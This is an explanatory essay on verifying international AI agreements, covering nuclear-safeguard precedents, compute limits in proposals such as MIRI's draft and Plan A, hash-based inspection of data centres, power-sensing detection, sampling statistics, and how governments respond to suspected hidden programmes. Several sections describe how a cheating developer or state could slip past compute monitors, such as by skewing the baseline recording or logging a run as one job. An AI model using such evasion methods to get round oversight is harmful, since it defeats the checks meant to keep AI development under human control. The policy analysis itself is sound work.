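Some proposals, modelled on nuclear safeguards, would let states keep large AI industries but require them to declare their chips and data centres and admit inspectors. Other proposals would ban training above a set amount of compute, so inspectors would look for forbidden training runs. Under a managed slowdown, AI would keep improving at an agreed pace, and inspectors would have to measure what models can do as well as how much compute went into them. Supporters of shared transparency want developers to publish most of their research, which would leave inspectors to confirm that nothing is missing. One agreement can combine several of these aims.

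### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and declare all their nuclear material. Inspectors measure the material, compare it with the plant's records, and install seals and cameras. The agency aims to detect quickly if a country diverts enough material for one bomb, which it puts at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form.

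Iraq had joined the treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its declared reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, where they found the declared material in place. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council sent inspectors with much wider powers, who discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of it was at Tuwaitha, in buildings the earlier inspectors had not entered.

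The IAEA's board responded by approving the Additional Protocol in 1997. Countries that adopt it also declare their uranium mines, their research on nuclear fuel, their factories for centrifuge parts and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if already on the site, and can swab surfaces to check for traces of uranium and plutonium. The host may cover equipment to protect secrets, as long as the inspectors can still answer their question. More than 140 countries have a protocol in force, but joining is voluntary.

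An AI agreement that covered only declared data centres would repeat the mistake made in Iraq. Koopmanschap and Barten found that eight AI proposals focused more on chips that inspectors already monitor than on new or hidden ones.

In other respects, nuclear safeguards are a poor model for verifying AI. Particles of enriched uranium can reveal a plant years after it has closed, but a chip that has trained a forbidden model looks the same as one that has only answered users' questions. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stays roughly constant, while the compute needed for a given level of AI keeps falling. Inspectors can weigh uranium with little risk to commercial secrets, but to check a computation they may need the code, data and weights, which a spy would also want.

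The most important difference between IAEA safeguards and AI verification may be political. The safeguards leave out the weapons programmes of the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including the United States and China, the two leading countries in AI. New START is a closer precedent because it let the United States and Russia each make up to 18 inspections a year at the other's nuclear bases. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and New START expired in February 2026.

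Inspectors could start visiting data centres now, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), but visits take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The strictest proposal limits training to 10^24 FLOP, which a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could perform in about seven hours. Monthly visits would probably miss a run that short, so the site needs equipment that records all the time.

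### Limits on training compute

The strictest limit is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training above 10^24 FLOP. Officials would have to approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be kept at a monitored site, and registering it would not be enough.

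Koopmanschap and Barten list three other proposals with thresholds, all from 2025: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. The table converts limits on processing speed into H100-equivalents. The last column shows how soon a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, running at 40% of its top speed, could reach the threshold for a ban.

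| Proposal | Training banned above | Approval or licence needed above | Limits on clusters, in H100-equivalents | Time to reach the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | Monitored sites only above 16 | 7 hours |
| *Toward a Global Regime* | 10^25 FLOP | None given | None given | 3 days |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above 100, ban above 10,000 | The site itself would be illegal |
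| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above 1,000, ban above 100,000 | 9.5 months |

MIRI's researchers chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. The limit would rule out even a repeat of the DeepSeek-V3 training run, though people could go on using existing models. A limit of 10^27 FLOP would disrupt the industry much less, but would allow training runs a thousand times larger than the lower limit permits.

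The cluster limit supports the ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP, because 16 H100s would need about five years to perform that much computation. But they would pass the approval threshold of 10^22 FLOP in 18 days, so a developer could carry out some runs that need approval without asking for it.

Progress in training methods would gradually undermine any fixed limit. MIRI's researchers use an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third every year. After three years it would have fallen 27-fold, so the cluster limit would have to drop from 16 chips to less than one to give the same protection. MIRI's researchers would therefore also ban research that makes general AI more capable. Inspectors would confirm that mid-sized training runs used only approved methods, and governments would interview researchers and encourage whistleblowers. MIRI's researchers concede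 that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that limiting compute alone would not work for long.

Under the draft, the United States and China would run the agreement through an executive council and do much of the checking with their own intelligence agencies, instead of creating a powerful inspectorate like the IAEA. This suits two governments that would not trust an international body with their security, but it gives smaller countries little say.

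### What states could verify, and when

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, gives the most optimistic assessment of verification. It assumes, pessimistically, that developers can spread training over many small sites, that methods improve quickly, and that armies and spy agencies use AI for secret work that a treaty would have to cover. It still concludes that states could verify rules on computing in data centres after five years of serious effort, though not today. Each site would need simple monitoring hardware, and the two sides would also need a data centre that both had examined and trusted to analyse confidential records.

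Other kinds of agreement differ in how easily they can be verified. States can already verify that partners are using pooled money or chips for a common goal, because the institution they create to do this keeps them informed. They can share chips or knowledge about risks if the state providing them can tolerate some misuse. Rules on AI in weapons would remain hard to verify even after five years, because weapons move around and armies will not let rivals study them.

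*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker of RAND and colleagues, describes six largely independent layers of verification. The three technical layers are security features built into AI chips, taps that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure power use or other physical signals. The other three, which depend on people, are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work. Each layer could in principle be enough to verify an agreement, so a state that defeated one would still have to defeat the rest.

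Governments could set up the three human layers soon, but a small, loyal team might keep its secret from all of them. The technical layers could provide firmer evidence, but Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around them until engineers solve a long list of problems. Security features in a chip also require trust in its maker, and China would not trust an American company. Engineers can add some taps and sensors to existing sites, but anyone able to tamper with equipment inside a site might defeat both, so these two layers are less independent than they appear.

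### Plan A

In July 2026, Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, the most detailed proposal for a managed slowdown. It describes year by year how the United States and China might delay superintelligence until 2040. The group calls this scenario Plan A and offers it as a recommendation, not a forecast.

In *Introducing Plan A*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the plan's writing, explains how the deal would work. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips. They trace existing chips through sales records and other evidence, and expect to find 98.5% of them. They then move the chips to "whitesites", licensed data centres that the other side can audit. Companies keep training models there, under a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same time and rate. In the mid-2030s the countries pause at models about as capable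 as the best human experts, and use them to work on alignment.

The plan described in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* would also have developers publish the architectures, training methods and alignment techniques from their frontier training sites, while data centres that serve customers would stay private. Each country would regulate its own companies, and everyone could see whether the countries' rules matched.

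Plan A assumes that someone will try to cheat. In its scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the roughly 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. About half of the world's chips would be doing AI research, so the open projects would have about 200 times as much computing power as the secret one. The 500,000 figure is realistic, since Epoch AI's middle estimate of the computing power already smuggled into China is somewhat larger.

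Other figures from the same group are less reassuring. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by one of the plan's authors, gives one member's middle estimate that China could divert about 0.5% of world compute. Alexander's figure of 98.5% leaves 1.5% unaccounted for. Out of 200 million H100-equivalents, these shares would be 1 million and 3 million, although they may refer to an earlier, smaller stock. The problem grows with the stock, because inspectors who can account for 99% of the world's chips might miss 200,000 out of 20 million but 2 million out of 200 million.

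The AI Futures Project gives a covert project in this scenario a less than 10% chance of success. *Five counterintuitive insights* gives about a 20% chance that a covert project overtakes the deal or is on course to do so, and about a 50% chance that the deal breaks down or seriously degrades in its first ten years. These are personal judgements about events with no close precedent, but they suggest that perfect detection would remove less than half of the danger.

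One reader of the plan pointed out that China might gain from cheating even if its secret project failed, because the deal would still have slowed America. The objection has some force, but the deal would also slow China's open projects, and discovery of the secret one could end the deal.

Under Plan A, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, to make a breakdown of the agreement less dangerous. Each side could then destroy its chips before the other seized them, and both would return to a smaller agreed stock. Friedman replies in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that valuable, exposed sites would tempt each side to strike early or destroy them in a false alarm. He prefers smaller steps such as mutual notifications, crisis hotlines and limited access to civilian sites. His criticism concerns where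 the chips would be located, and states could adopt Plan A's auditing without locating them there.

### Checking a declared site without exposing its secrets

An inspector needs to know that a site is doing what its owner declared, but the owner wants to reveal nothing else. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes to satisfy both by separating the recording of evidence from its examination.

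The method depends on hashes. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Anyone who has the file can calculate the code again, but nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from the code, and the smallest change to the file produces a different one. An owner who has handed over a hash can therefore prove later that a record is the original. A check would go as follows:

1. Inspectors confirm that the chips can communicate with the outside world only through certain cables. Guards and cameras record who touches the equipment.
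2. A simple device on each cable, called a network tap, calculates hashes of all the traffic. It cannot interpret the contents.
3. The hashes leave the site through a glass fibre that sends the same signal to both sides. The owner calculates them again to make sure that the tap has sent nothing else.
4. The owner stores the traffic and keeps a log that says what each part of it was, such as a user's question and the model's answer.
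5. Later, the inspectors choose hashes at random. The owner has to load the matching records into an isolated computer room on the site.
6. Each side has its own computers in the room. They confirm that the records match the hashes, repeat the job with the declared model and code, and compare the result with the original.
7. Software then checks whether the job broke a rule, for example because it was training that the owner had logged as answering questions.
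8. The room releases a verdict only if both sides' computers agree. If nothing is wrong, the inspectors learn just that the sampled jobs passed.

The two sets of computers are necessary because neither government could trust a chip made by the other. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip in ways that are nearly impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope. In Cankaya's design, both sides need to inspect only simple parts, such as the fibre splitters, which contain no electronics where sabotage could be hidden. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a similar design for a gateway that records a site's network traffic. Neither design has been built.

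If the owner cannot produce a record that matches a hash, it fails the check. A job that gives a different result when rerun is harder to interpret. The owner may have lied about the job, but chips can also produce tiny rounding differences that change a model's answer. Developers can avoid most of these differences with software that always calculates in the same order, and the AI company Thinking Machines reports a slowdown of about 5% from doing so.

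The taps record only the traffic entering and leaving a group of servers, because the much heavier traffic between the chips inside is expensive to record. Inspectors therefore need another way to find out whether the chips have done work that never appeared on the tapped cables.

### Measuring power

Sensors can show how hard a site's chips have worked, and inspectors can compare this with the declared jobs. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents has 16.8 million chip-hours available a week. If the sensors suggested that it had used 15 million and the declared jobs accounted for only 14 million, the unexplained million would be enough for a training run of 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is above MIRI's limit. A measurement error of 7% could hide that run, so measuring total power is a better check on a high limit than on a low one.

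The pattern of power use over time reveals more than the total. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. He trained a program only on recordings of permitted work, so that it would flag anything unfamiliar. He then hid short bursts of training among ordinary use of a model. The program caught all 188 bursts, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

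The result is promising, but the test was very small. Kimpson used a single chip and a model thousands of times smaller than leading ones, and nobody adjusted the hidden training to evade this particular program. One false alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, but if 100,000 chips each produced one every 8.8 hours, inspectors would face more than 11,000 an hour.

The more serious weakness is the recording of permitted work, which the inspectors make on the owner's chips. The program scores how unusual each five seconds of current is, and raises an alarm when the score is above a level that only 5% of the recording exceeds. When Kimpson slipped 18 samples of training in among 340 permitted ones, just over 5% of the total, that level rose so far that the program missed every sample of one kind of hidden training. False alarms did not increase, so inspectors would have had no warning. They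 could test the program by running some training openly, which exposes certain faults, but that test would have missed this one because the program would still have recognised undisguised training. Inspectors should therefore have complete control of the chips while they make the recording.

### How many jobs to re-run

Re-running every job would require a second data centre as large as the first. Re-running a random sample takes much less computing power. If a share p of a site's jobs is illicit and inspectors re-run n jobs chosen at random, the chance that they pick at least one illicit job is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

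Suppose that 1% of the jobs are illicit. The chance that all 300 sampled jobs are innocent is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so inspectors have about a 95% chance of finding at least one illicit job. If only 0.1% of the jobs are illicit, that chance falls to 26%, and inspectors would need to sample about 3,000 jobs to bring it back to 95%. As a rule of thumb, the sample size needed for a 95% chance is three divided by the illicit share, and it hardly depends on how many jobs the site runs in total.

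Repeated checks make illicit jobs much easier to detect. If inspectors re-ran 300 jobs every day, a site where 0.1% of jobs were illicit would have a 74% chance of escaping detection on the first day, but only about a 5% chance of escaping it for ten days. Cankaya notes that a state cheating in secret has to succeed every time, and that it has no reason to try once the chance of discovery multiplied by the resulting loss exceeds the expected gain. That loss must be nearly four times the gain if the chance of discovery is 26%, but only slightly more than the gain if it is 95%.

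The calculation assumes that inspectors recognise every illicit job they re-run. If they recognised only half, inspectors who sampled 300 jobs would have a 78% chance of catching a site where 1% of jobs are illicit.

The definition of a job also matters. An owner could log a whole training run as one job among a million, and a random sample of 300 jobs would then have a 0.03% chance of including it. Inspectors can avoid this problem by sampling chip-hours instead of log entries. If the run used 1% of the site's chip-hours, a random sample of 300 chip-hours would have a 95% chance of including part of it.

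Honest errors limit how much sampling inspectors can sensibly do. Suppose one honest job in 10,000 fails to reproduce. Inspectors who re-ran 300 jobs a day would see about 11 such failures a year at an innocent site. If they treated each as a violation, the agreement would soon collapse, but if they ignored them all, a cheat could pass off real violations as faults. Both sides would have to agree on a normal failure rate beforehand.

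The equipment looks affordable. It would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of a new data centre, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. For the site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, whose chips and buildings cost $4 billion to $6.25 billion, that is $4 million to $63 million.

### Objections and replies

Companies and governments will fear that inspections leak secrets. Model weights are fairly easy to protect because they are large. If a spy could smuggle out 1,000 bits a second through a compromised device, stealing a trillion-byte model would take about 250 years. But a few pages of text describing a new training method could leak in under two minutes at the same rate. No inspection scheme can guarantee that someone who has seen an idea that short won't leak it.

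Plan A proposes publishing most ideas instead of trying to protect them. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a Plan A co-author, estimates what this would cost compared with two more secretive options. Under filtered transparency, chosen auditors would see everything but live in isolation and send out only agreed safety information. Under algorithmic security, the auditors could send out almost nothing.

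| Level of openness | Progress in methods and data that leaks | All progress that a covert project could use | Safety information that reaches the outside world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 38% | 90% |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 24% | 40% |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 7% | None |

The post labels the first column of figures as the share protected, but its totals add up only if this is the share that leaks. All the figures are guesses, but they illustrate the trade-off a negotiator would face. In this estimate, moving from filtered to total transparency more than doubles what outsiders learn about safety, but also gives a cheat about 60% more information to use.

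Military sites are harder to verify because no army wants rival inspectors in its command centres, but an agreement that left these sites out would exempt the places where a state might put a secret project. Negotiators could allow each military site a small number of unmonitored chips, enough to run finished models, and require all large-scale training to take place elsewhere. The number allowed would have to depend on the agreement's limit on training compute. With 1,000 H100-equivalents, an army could complete a 10^24 FLOP training run in about a month, but would need eight years for 10^26 FLOP. An exemption of that size would undermine MIRI's agreement but do little harm to one with a much higher limit.

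Bargaining over who leads could prevent a deal before anyone discusses inspections. China might refuse a freeze because it preserves today's ranking, while the United States might refuse a shared ceiling because it lets the weaker side catch up. Alexander expects China to accept Plan A because it would turn a race that China is losing into an enforced tie, but that is also the best argument an American opponent could make against the plan. MIRI's researchers admit that their draft would give up the American lead, but they estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company was only about six months behind. Anyone who believes that the race could kill everyone would find so short a lead easy to give up, but people who don't believe this would consider it a large loss.

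Some people, such as Aschenbrenner, would prefer democracies to secure a lead before negotiating, since a stronger country can offer more and demand more. But while they wait, chips spread and training needs fewer of them, so an agreement becomes harder to verify. MIRI's researchers thought in 2025 that large secret state-run sites probably did not exist yet, but warned that this could change as governments realised what superintelligence would mean for their power. A rival might also use the delay to build such a site because it expected to negotiate from weakness.

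Both camps have a reason to develop verification technology now, since even a country that wants to negotiate later will need it then. The think tank IFP recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that checks on exported chips could serve as a trial. American officials already need to know where exported chips are and who uses them, and they could test remote video inspections of foreign data centres without waiting for a treaty.

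### What the diplomatic proposals of November 2026 would verify

On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. Governments would still have to decide whether the overseers examine chips, training runs or finished models. Harack and colleagues expect checks on data centres to take years of work, so overseers under a framework agreed by late 2027 could at first verify little beyond what states chose to declare.

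Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which is about models, on 9 November. Neither the United States nor China signed. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings of serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. An outside tester can confirm how a model performs, but not that the company has handed over its strongest one.

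OpenAI's proposal resembles Plan A's moving ceiling. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them only when developers can show adequate safeguards. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, in The Next Web, reports that they suggested perplexity as the measure, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely next words.

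Inspectors could easily measure perplexity by running an agreed text through the model. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered on 4 December to work with OpenAI on the idea, but warned in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected its use to push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Even with a better measure, inspectors would need the site checks described above to make sure a laboratory was not training a stronger model than the one it submitted. The proposed agreement is among laboratories, so it would not cover a government's own project unless the government joined too.

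## Acting on a suspicion

A government that sees signs of a hidden AI programme usually has to respond before it knows whether the programme exists. It can ask questions in private, request an inspection, publish what it knows, impose sanctions or, under some proposals, use force. Doing too little lets a real programme continue, while doing too much punishes an innocent country. Governments did too little about Soviet biological weapons in the 1980s and far too much about Iraq in 2003.

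### How often an alarm is false

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of states have a hidden programme. A test, such as a review of satellite images and electricity records, detects 80% of real programmes but also wrongly flags 5% of innocent states. Among 2,000 states, 100 have a programme, and the test flags 80 of them. It also flags 95 of the 1,900 innocent states. Only 80 of the 175 flagged states, or about 46%, therefore have a programme. Most of the flags are false, even though the test correctly clears 95% of innocent states, because innocent states are far more common.

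A second test with the same error rates helps a lot if its mistakes are independent of the first test's. It would flag 32 of the 40 guilty states and only about 2.4 of the 47.5 innocent ones, so a state flagged by both tests would have a 93% chance of being guilty. If the second test cleared the state, the probability of guilt would fall to 15%. But a government that acted only when both tests flagged a state would catch 64% of real programmes instead of 80%.

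As with searches that find nothing, a second test adds less when it makes the same mistakes as the first. If the same odd-looking military building misled both tests in half of the false alarms, two flags would mean only a 57% chance of guilt. The chance of guilt also depends on the starting probability, so honest analysts can disagree about the same evidence. If the starting probability is 1% instead of 5%, one flag gives a 14% chance of guilt and two independent flags give 72%.

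How sure a government needs to be depends on how bad each mistake would be. If H is the harm from attacking an innocent state and M is the harm from ignoring a guilty one, attacking does less expected harm when the probability of guilt is above H/(H + M). Someone who thinks a wrongful attack is nine times as bad as a missed programme should require 90% certainty, which two flags barely provide. Someone who fears that a missed programme could kill everyone might reverse the ratio and attack at 10%. A single flag would then be enough, although most of the countries attacked would be innocent. The formula assumes that an attack would stop a real programme and that there is no milder response. Both assumptions are usually wrong, which is a good reason to take smaller steps first.

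### Biopreparat: a real programme that continued

The Soviet Union ratified the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975. The treaty banned the development and stockpiling of germ weapons but did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. By then the Soviet government had already set up Biopreparat, the supposed maker of medicines. Biopreparat and the army's own laboratories became part of the largest germ weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff.

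The best early evidence was an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in April 1979, which killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a leak from a nearby military laboratory, and the US government raised the matter publicly in March 1980. But some outside scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the meat explanation plausible. The United States damaged its credibility in 1981 by accusing the Soviet Union of supplying poisons that fell as "yellow rain" in South-East Asia. Meselson and other scientists concluded that the yellow rain was bee droppings.

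In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. He described a programme far larger than Western agencies had imagined. The British and American governments kept their complaints private, partly to avoid weakening the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. In January 1991 their experts visited four sites, where their hosts denied everything and kept them out of some areas. In 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak and ordered the programme to stop. A team led by Meselson visited the city that year and showed that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

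Western agencies rightly suspected a violation but badly underestimated its size, while Meselson was too willing to accept an innocent explanation. The outbreak alone could not show who was right, because anthrax also occurred naturally in the region. Inspectors with a right to enter the laboratory and interview its staff might have settled the argument a decade earlier.

### Iraq: an invasion over weapons that were not there

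After the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear work in 1991, Saddam Hussein's government kept lying about its biological weapons until 1995. UN inspectors left in December 1998. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most of them thought it was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

Some of the evidence was physical. Iraq had tried to buy thousands of aluminium tubes, which CIA analysts thought were for enriching uranium. The Department of Energy's centrifuge specialists correctly thought they were for artillery rockets. Other evidence came from an Iraqi engineer in Germany, code-named Curveball, who described germ laboratories on lorries. German intelligence passed on his story in about 100 reports but did not let the CIA interview him. Because the reports all came from one man, they did not corroborate each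 other. Another source seemed to confirm the story, but the Defense Intelligence Agency had already warned that he was a fabricator. Curveball later admitted that he had made the story up.

The inspectors returned in November 2002 and carried out more than 700 inspections without finding any stockpiles. In early March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that documents about Iraqi purchases of uranium from Niger were forgeries. American officials treated the empty searches as a sign that Iraq was hiding its weapons well. An analyst who began 80% sure that the weapons existed, and who thought inspectors had a 70% chance of finding them if they did, should have been only about 55% sure after an empty search.

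The United States and its allies invaded Iraq on 20 March. American-led investigators later concluded that it had destroyed its chemical stocks and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. Troops found only munitions from before then. Saddam had left some doubt about his weapons partly to deter Iran. By the time American forces left in 2011, more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians had died violently, and nearly 4,500 American service members had died.

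A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about Iraq's weapons. Analysts had assumed that a government that once lied must still be lying, and political leaders then presented uncertain evidence as fact. The inspectors, who could visit the sites, had a more accurate picture than the agencies, which relied on defectors and purchasing records.

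### Grading the evidence and choosing a response

NATO intelligence officers grade each report twice, with a letter from A to F for the reliability of the source and a number from 1 to 6 for how likely the information is to be true. Separate grades are useful for assessing suspected AI programmes because a satellite image can be excellent evidence that a site has a 200-megawatt substation but poor evidence that the electricity powers a secret training run. Analysts should also trace every report to its origin, so that they do not count one source several times, and write down the best innocent explanation for the evidence.

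The next step is to ask the suspected government a specific question in private, such as what the substation is for. This lets an innocent government answer without public embarrassment, but a guilty one can invent a story or move equipment, and either may learn how the asking government collects intelligence. The suspected government may also not know the answer. The think tank IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* points out that independent companies make many of the key decisions about American AI.

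The authorities that a foreign government might ask for help often have little power. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) identified eleven jurisdictions with a body that evaluates AI. Of these bodies, only the European Union's AI Office could act on its findings.

If the answer is unsatisfactory, the government can ask for a challenge inspection. A site with 100,000 H100s has about 12,500 servers, weighing roughly 1,600 tonnes in total. The owner could not easily remove them in a day, but could delete a model in minutes. An unnecessary inspection exposes military or commercial secrets and makes the next request harder to justify. Countries have reason to suspect inspectors of spying, because American intelligence used the UN inspections of the 1990s to eavesdrop on Saddam's government. A refusal is therefore a reason for more suspicion,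 but not proof of guilt.

Publishing the evidence lets independent experts test it, but it can also expose an informant and make it hard for the accuser to back down. In February 2003 the American Secretary of State, Colin Powell, described Curveball's mobile laboratories to the Security Council as fact. A false accusation about AI could lead a rival that believed it to start racing. A government can reduce this risk by publishing its doubts and the innocent explanations along with the evidence.

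A military attack causes deaths that nobody can reverse, but sanctions can begin with measures that are easy to reverse, such as suspending chip exports. Sanctions should lapse unless officials present fresh evidence. Broad sanctions hurt people who had no part in the decision and may persuade an innocent country to leave the agreement.

The table gives one possible order of responses. The evidence required rises with the harm that a mistake would cause.

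| Response | Evidence that could justify it | Cost if the state is innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Closer watching | One weak sign, such as heavy construction at a military site | Analysts' time |
| Private question | A physical sign with no clear explanation, or one credible witness | Some embarrassment, and clues about how the accuser gathers intelligence |
| Challenge inspection | A poor answer, plus evidence that points to a particular site | Exposed secrets, and less trust in the next request |
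| Publication | Agreement between independent sources, or a refusal to allow any inspection | A damaged reputation, and rivals who may start racing |
| Sanctions | Strong evidence of two independent kinds, or proven obstruction of inspectors | Economic harm, and a reason to leave the agreement |
| Force | Near certainty about the location, purpose and urgency of the project, if force is ever justified | Deaths, and possibly a nuclear war |

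The claim about Beijing Military City, with a probability well below 1% in the earlier example, would justify only closer watching.

### The graduated response in MIRI's draft

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets out a similar series of steps with short deadlines. A country that receives a question must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If doubts remain, the accuser can ask the agreement's executive council for a challenge inspection. The host must let inspectors in within 24 hours of the council's decision. Meanwhile, officials can watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the accuser and the accused approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 such visits a year.

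If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the country give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". These include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The draft describes them as a last resort, to be used only after sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council, except in an emergency. A country that attacks must publish its reasons and targets and say what would make it stop. Other members promise not to retaliate, and the council later reviews whether the attack was necessary and proportionate.

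The deadlines are short by diplomatic standards, but they leave time for a lot of AI training. In the five days allowed for an answer and the one allowed for access, a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, 20 times the draft's limit for a training run. Inspectors would still find the chips, so the delay is a bigger obstacle to stopping a run than to discovering a hidden site.

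A more serious weakness is that an inspection needs the consent of every council member, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own territory. MIRI's researchers modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it. Even so, no country requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years. The draft partly compensates for these vetoes by giving American and Chinese intelligence agencies all the monitoring data.

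The rules on force are much looser. The draft lets a single country attack if it has "credible evidence" of a project to develop superintelligence, a term the draft does not define. The council reviews the attack afterwards, and the attacker may sit on the council. A country that knows it is innocent is also unlikely to keep a promise not to retaliate. MIRI's researchers reply that states will act in self-defence whatever a treaty says, and that written rules make the threat clearer and harder to misuse. They cite the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998 as a precedent but do not discuss the 2003 invasion.

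Iraq is a warning about "verification at gunpoint", which MIRI describes in a post on covert projects. Leaders would threaten to destroy a country's AI infrastructure unless it proved that it was obeying the rules, but an innocent country may be unable to prove that nothing is hidden. The writer guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring worldwide, so missing chips alone could not show which country was cheating. To judge how serious the danger is, an international body could run a closely supervised project with as many chips as a covert one might have and see what it could achieve. The writer is undecided about this idea because the supervised project could itself create a dangerous system.

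A reader of the post objected that a drug cartel could buy chips and hire researchers who had lost their jobs. MIRI replied that members would fight chip smuggling and that few people have the necessary skills. Those obstacles may stop a cartel, but the draft's questions and inspections work only when there is a government that can answer.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence that does not need a treaty, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They expect powerful states to sabotage any rival that seems close to controlling superintelligence. If every state expects this, none should dare to seek that control.

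Under the plan defended in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a state would begin with covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run, then move to open cyberattacks and finally to strikes on data centres. The main trigger should be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* defends the plan on the grounds that leading projects are easy to sabotage, because their data centres are large and hot, their security is poor and their chips depend on fragile supply chains.

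The resemblance to nuclear deterrence is limited. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a formal model of the race to AGI, starts with a state considering a nuclear first strike. If π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons, D the attacker's loss from retaliation and I its loss from the attack itself, the strike is worthwhile only if the value of success exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. With I = 1, D = 100 and π = 10%, that value must exceed 910. If D doubles, it must exceed 1,810, so worse retaliation makes a strike less attractive.

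In the model's AGI race, the loser can no longer retaliate, and a state that holds back is still exposed to a disaster caused by its rival's AI, so a greater danger gives neither side a reason to wait. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage does not depend on retaliation, because it happens before the rival succeeds. However, sabotage works only if a state finds the project and disables it in time.

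Finding a secret project may be the hardest part. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of American officials who see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence and order sabotage. They could also miss a real project whose progress came from better methods instead of more chips, the kind of progress that surprised senior American officials when DeepSeek succeeded in January 2025. Satellites may miss data centres below about 10 megawatts.

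The threat of attack gives a state a strong reason to hide its best project, spread false information about its progress and guard against spies. Each of these responses makes a mistaken attack more likely. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes a scenario in which a state fires missiles at the wrong data centre because its rival has begun to conceal its work. The paper adds that better security could rule out sabotage and cyberattacks, leaving missiles as the only credible threat.

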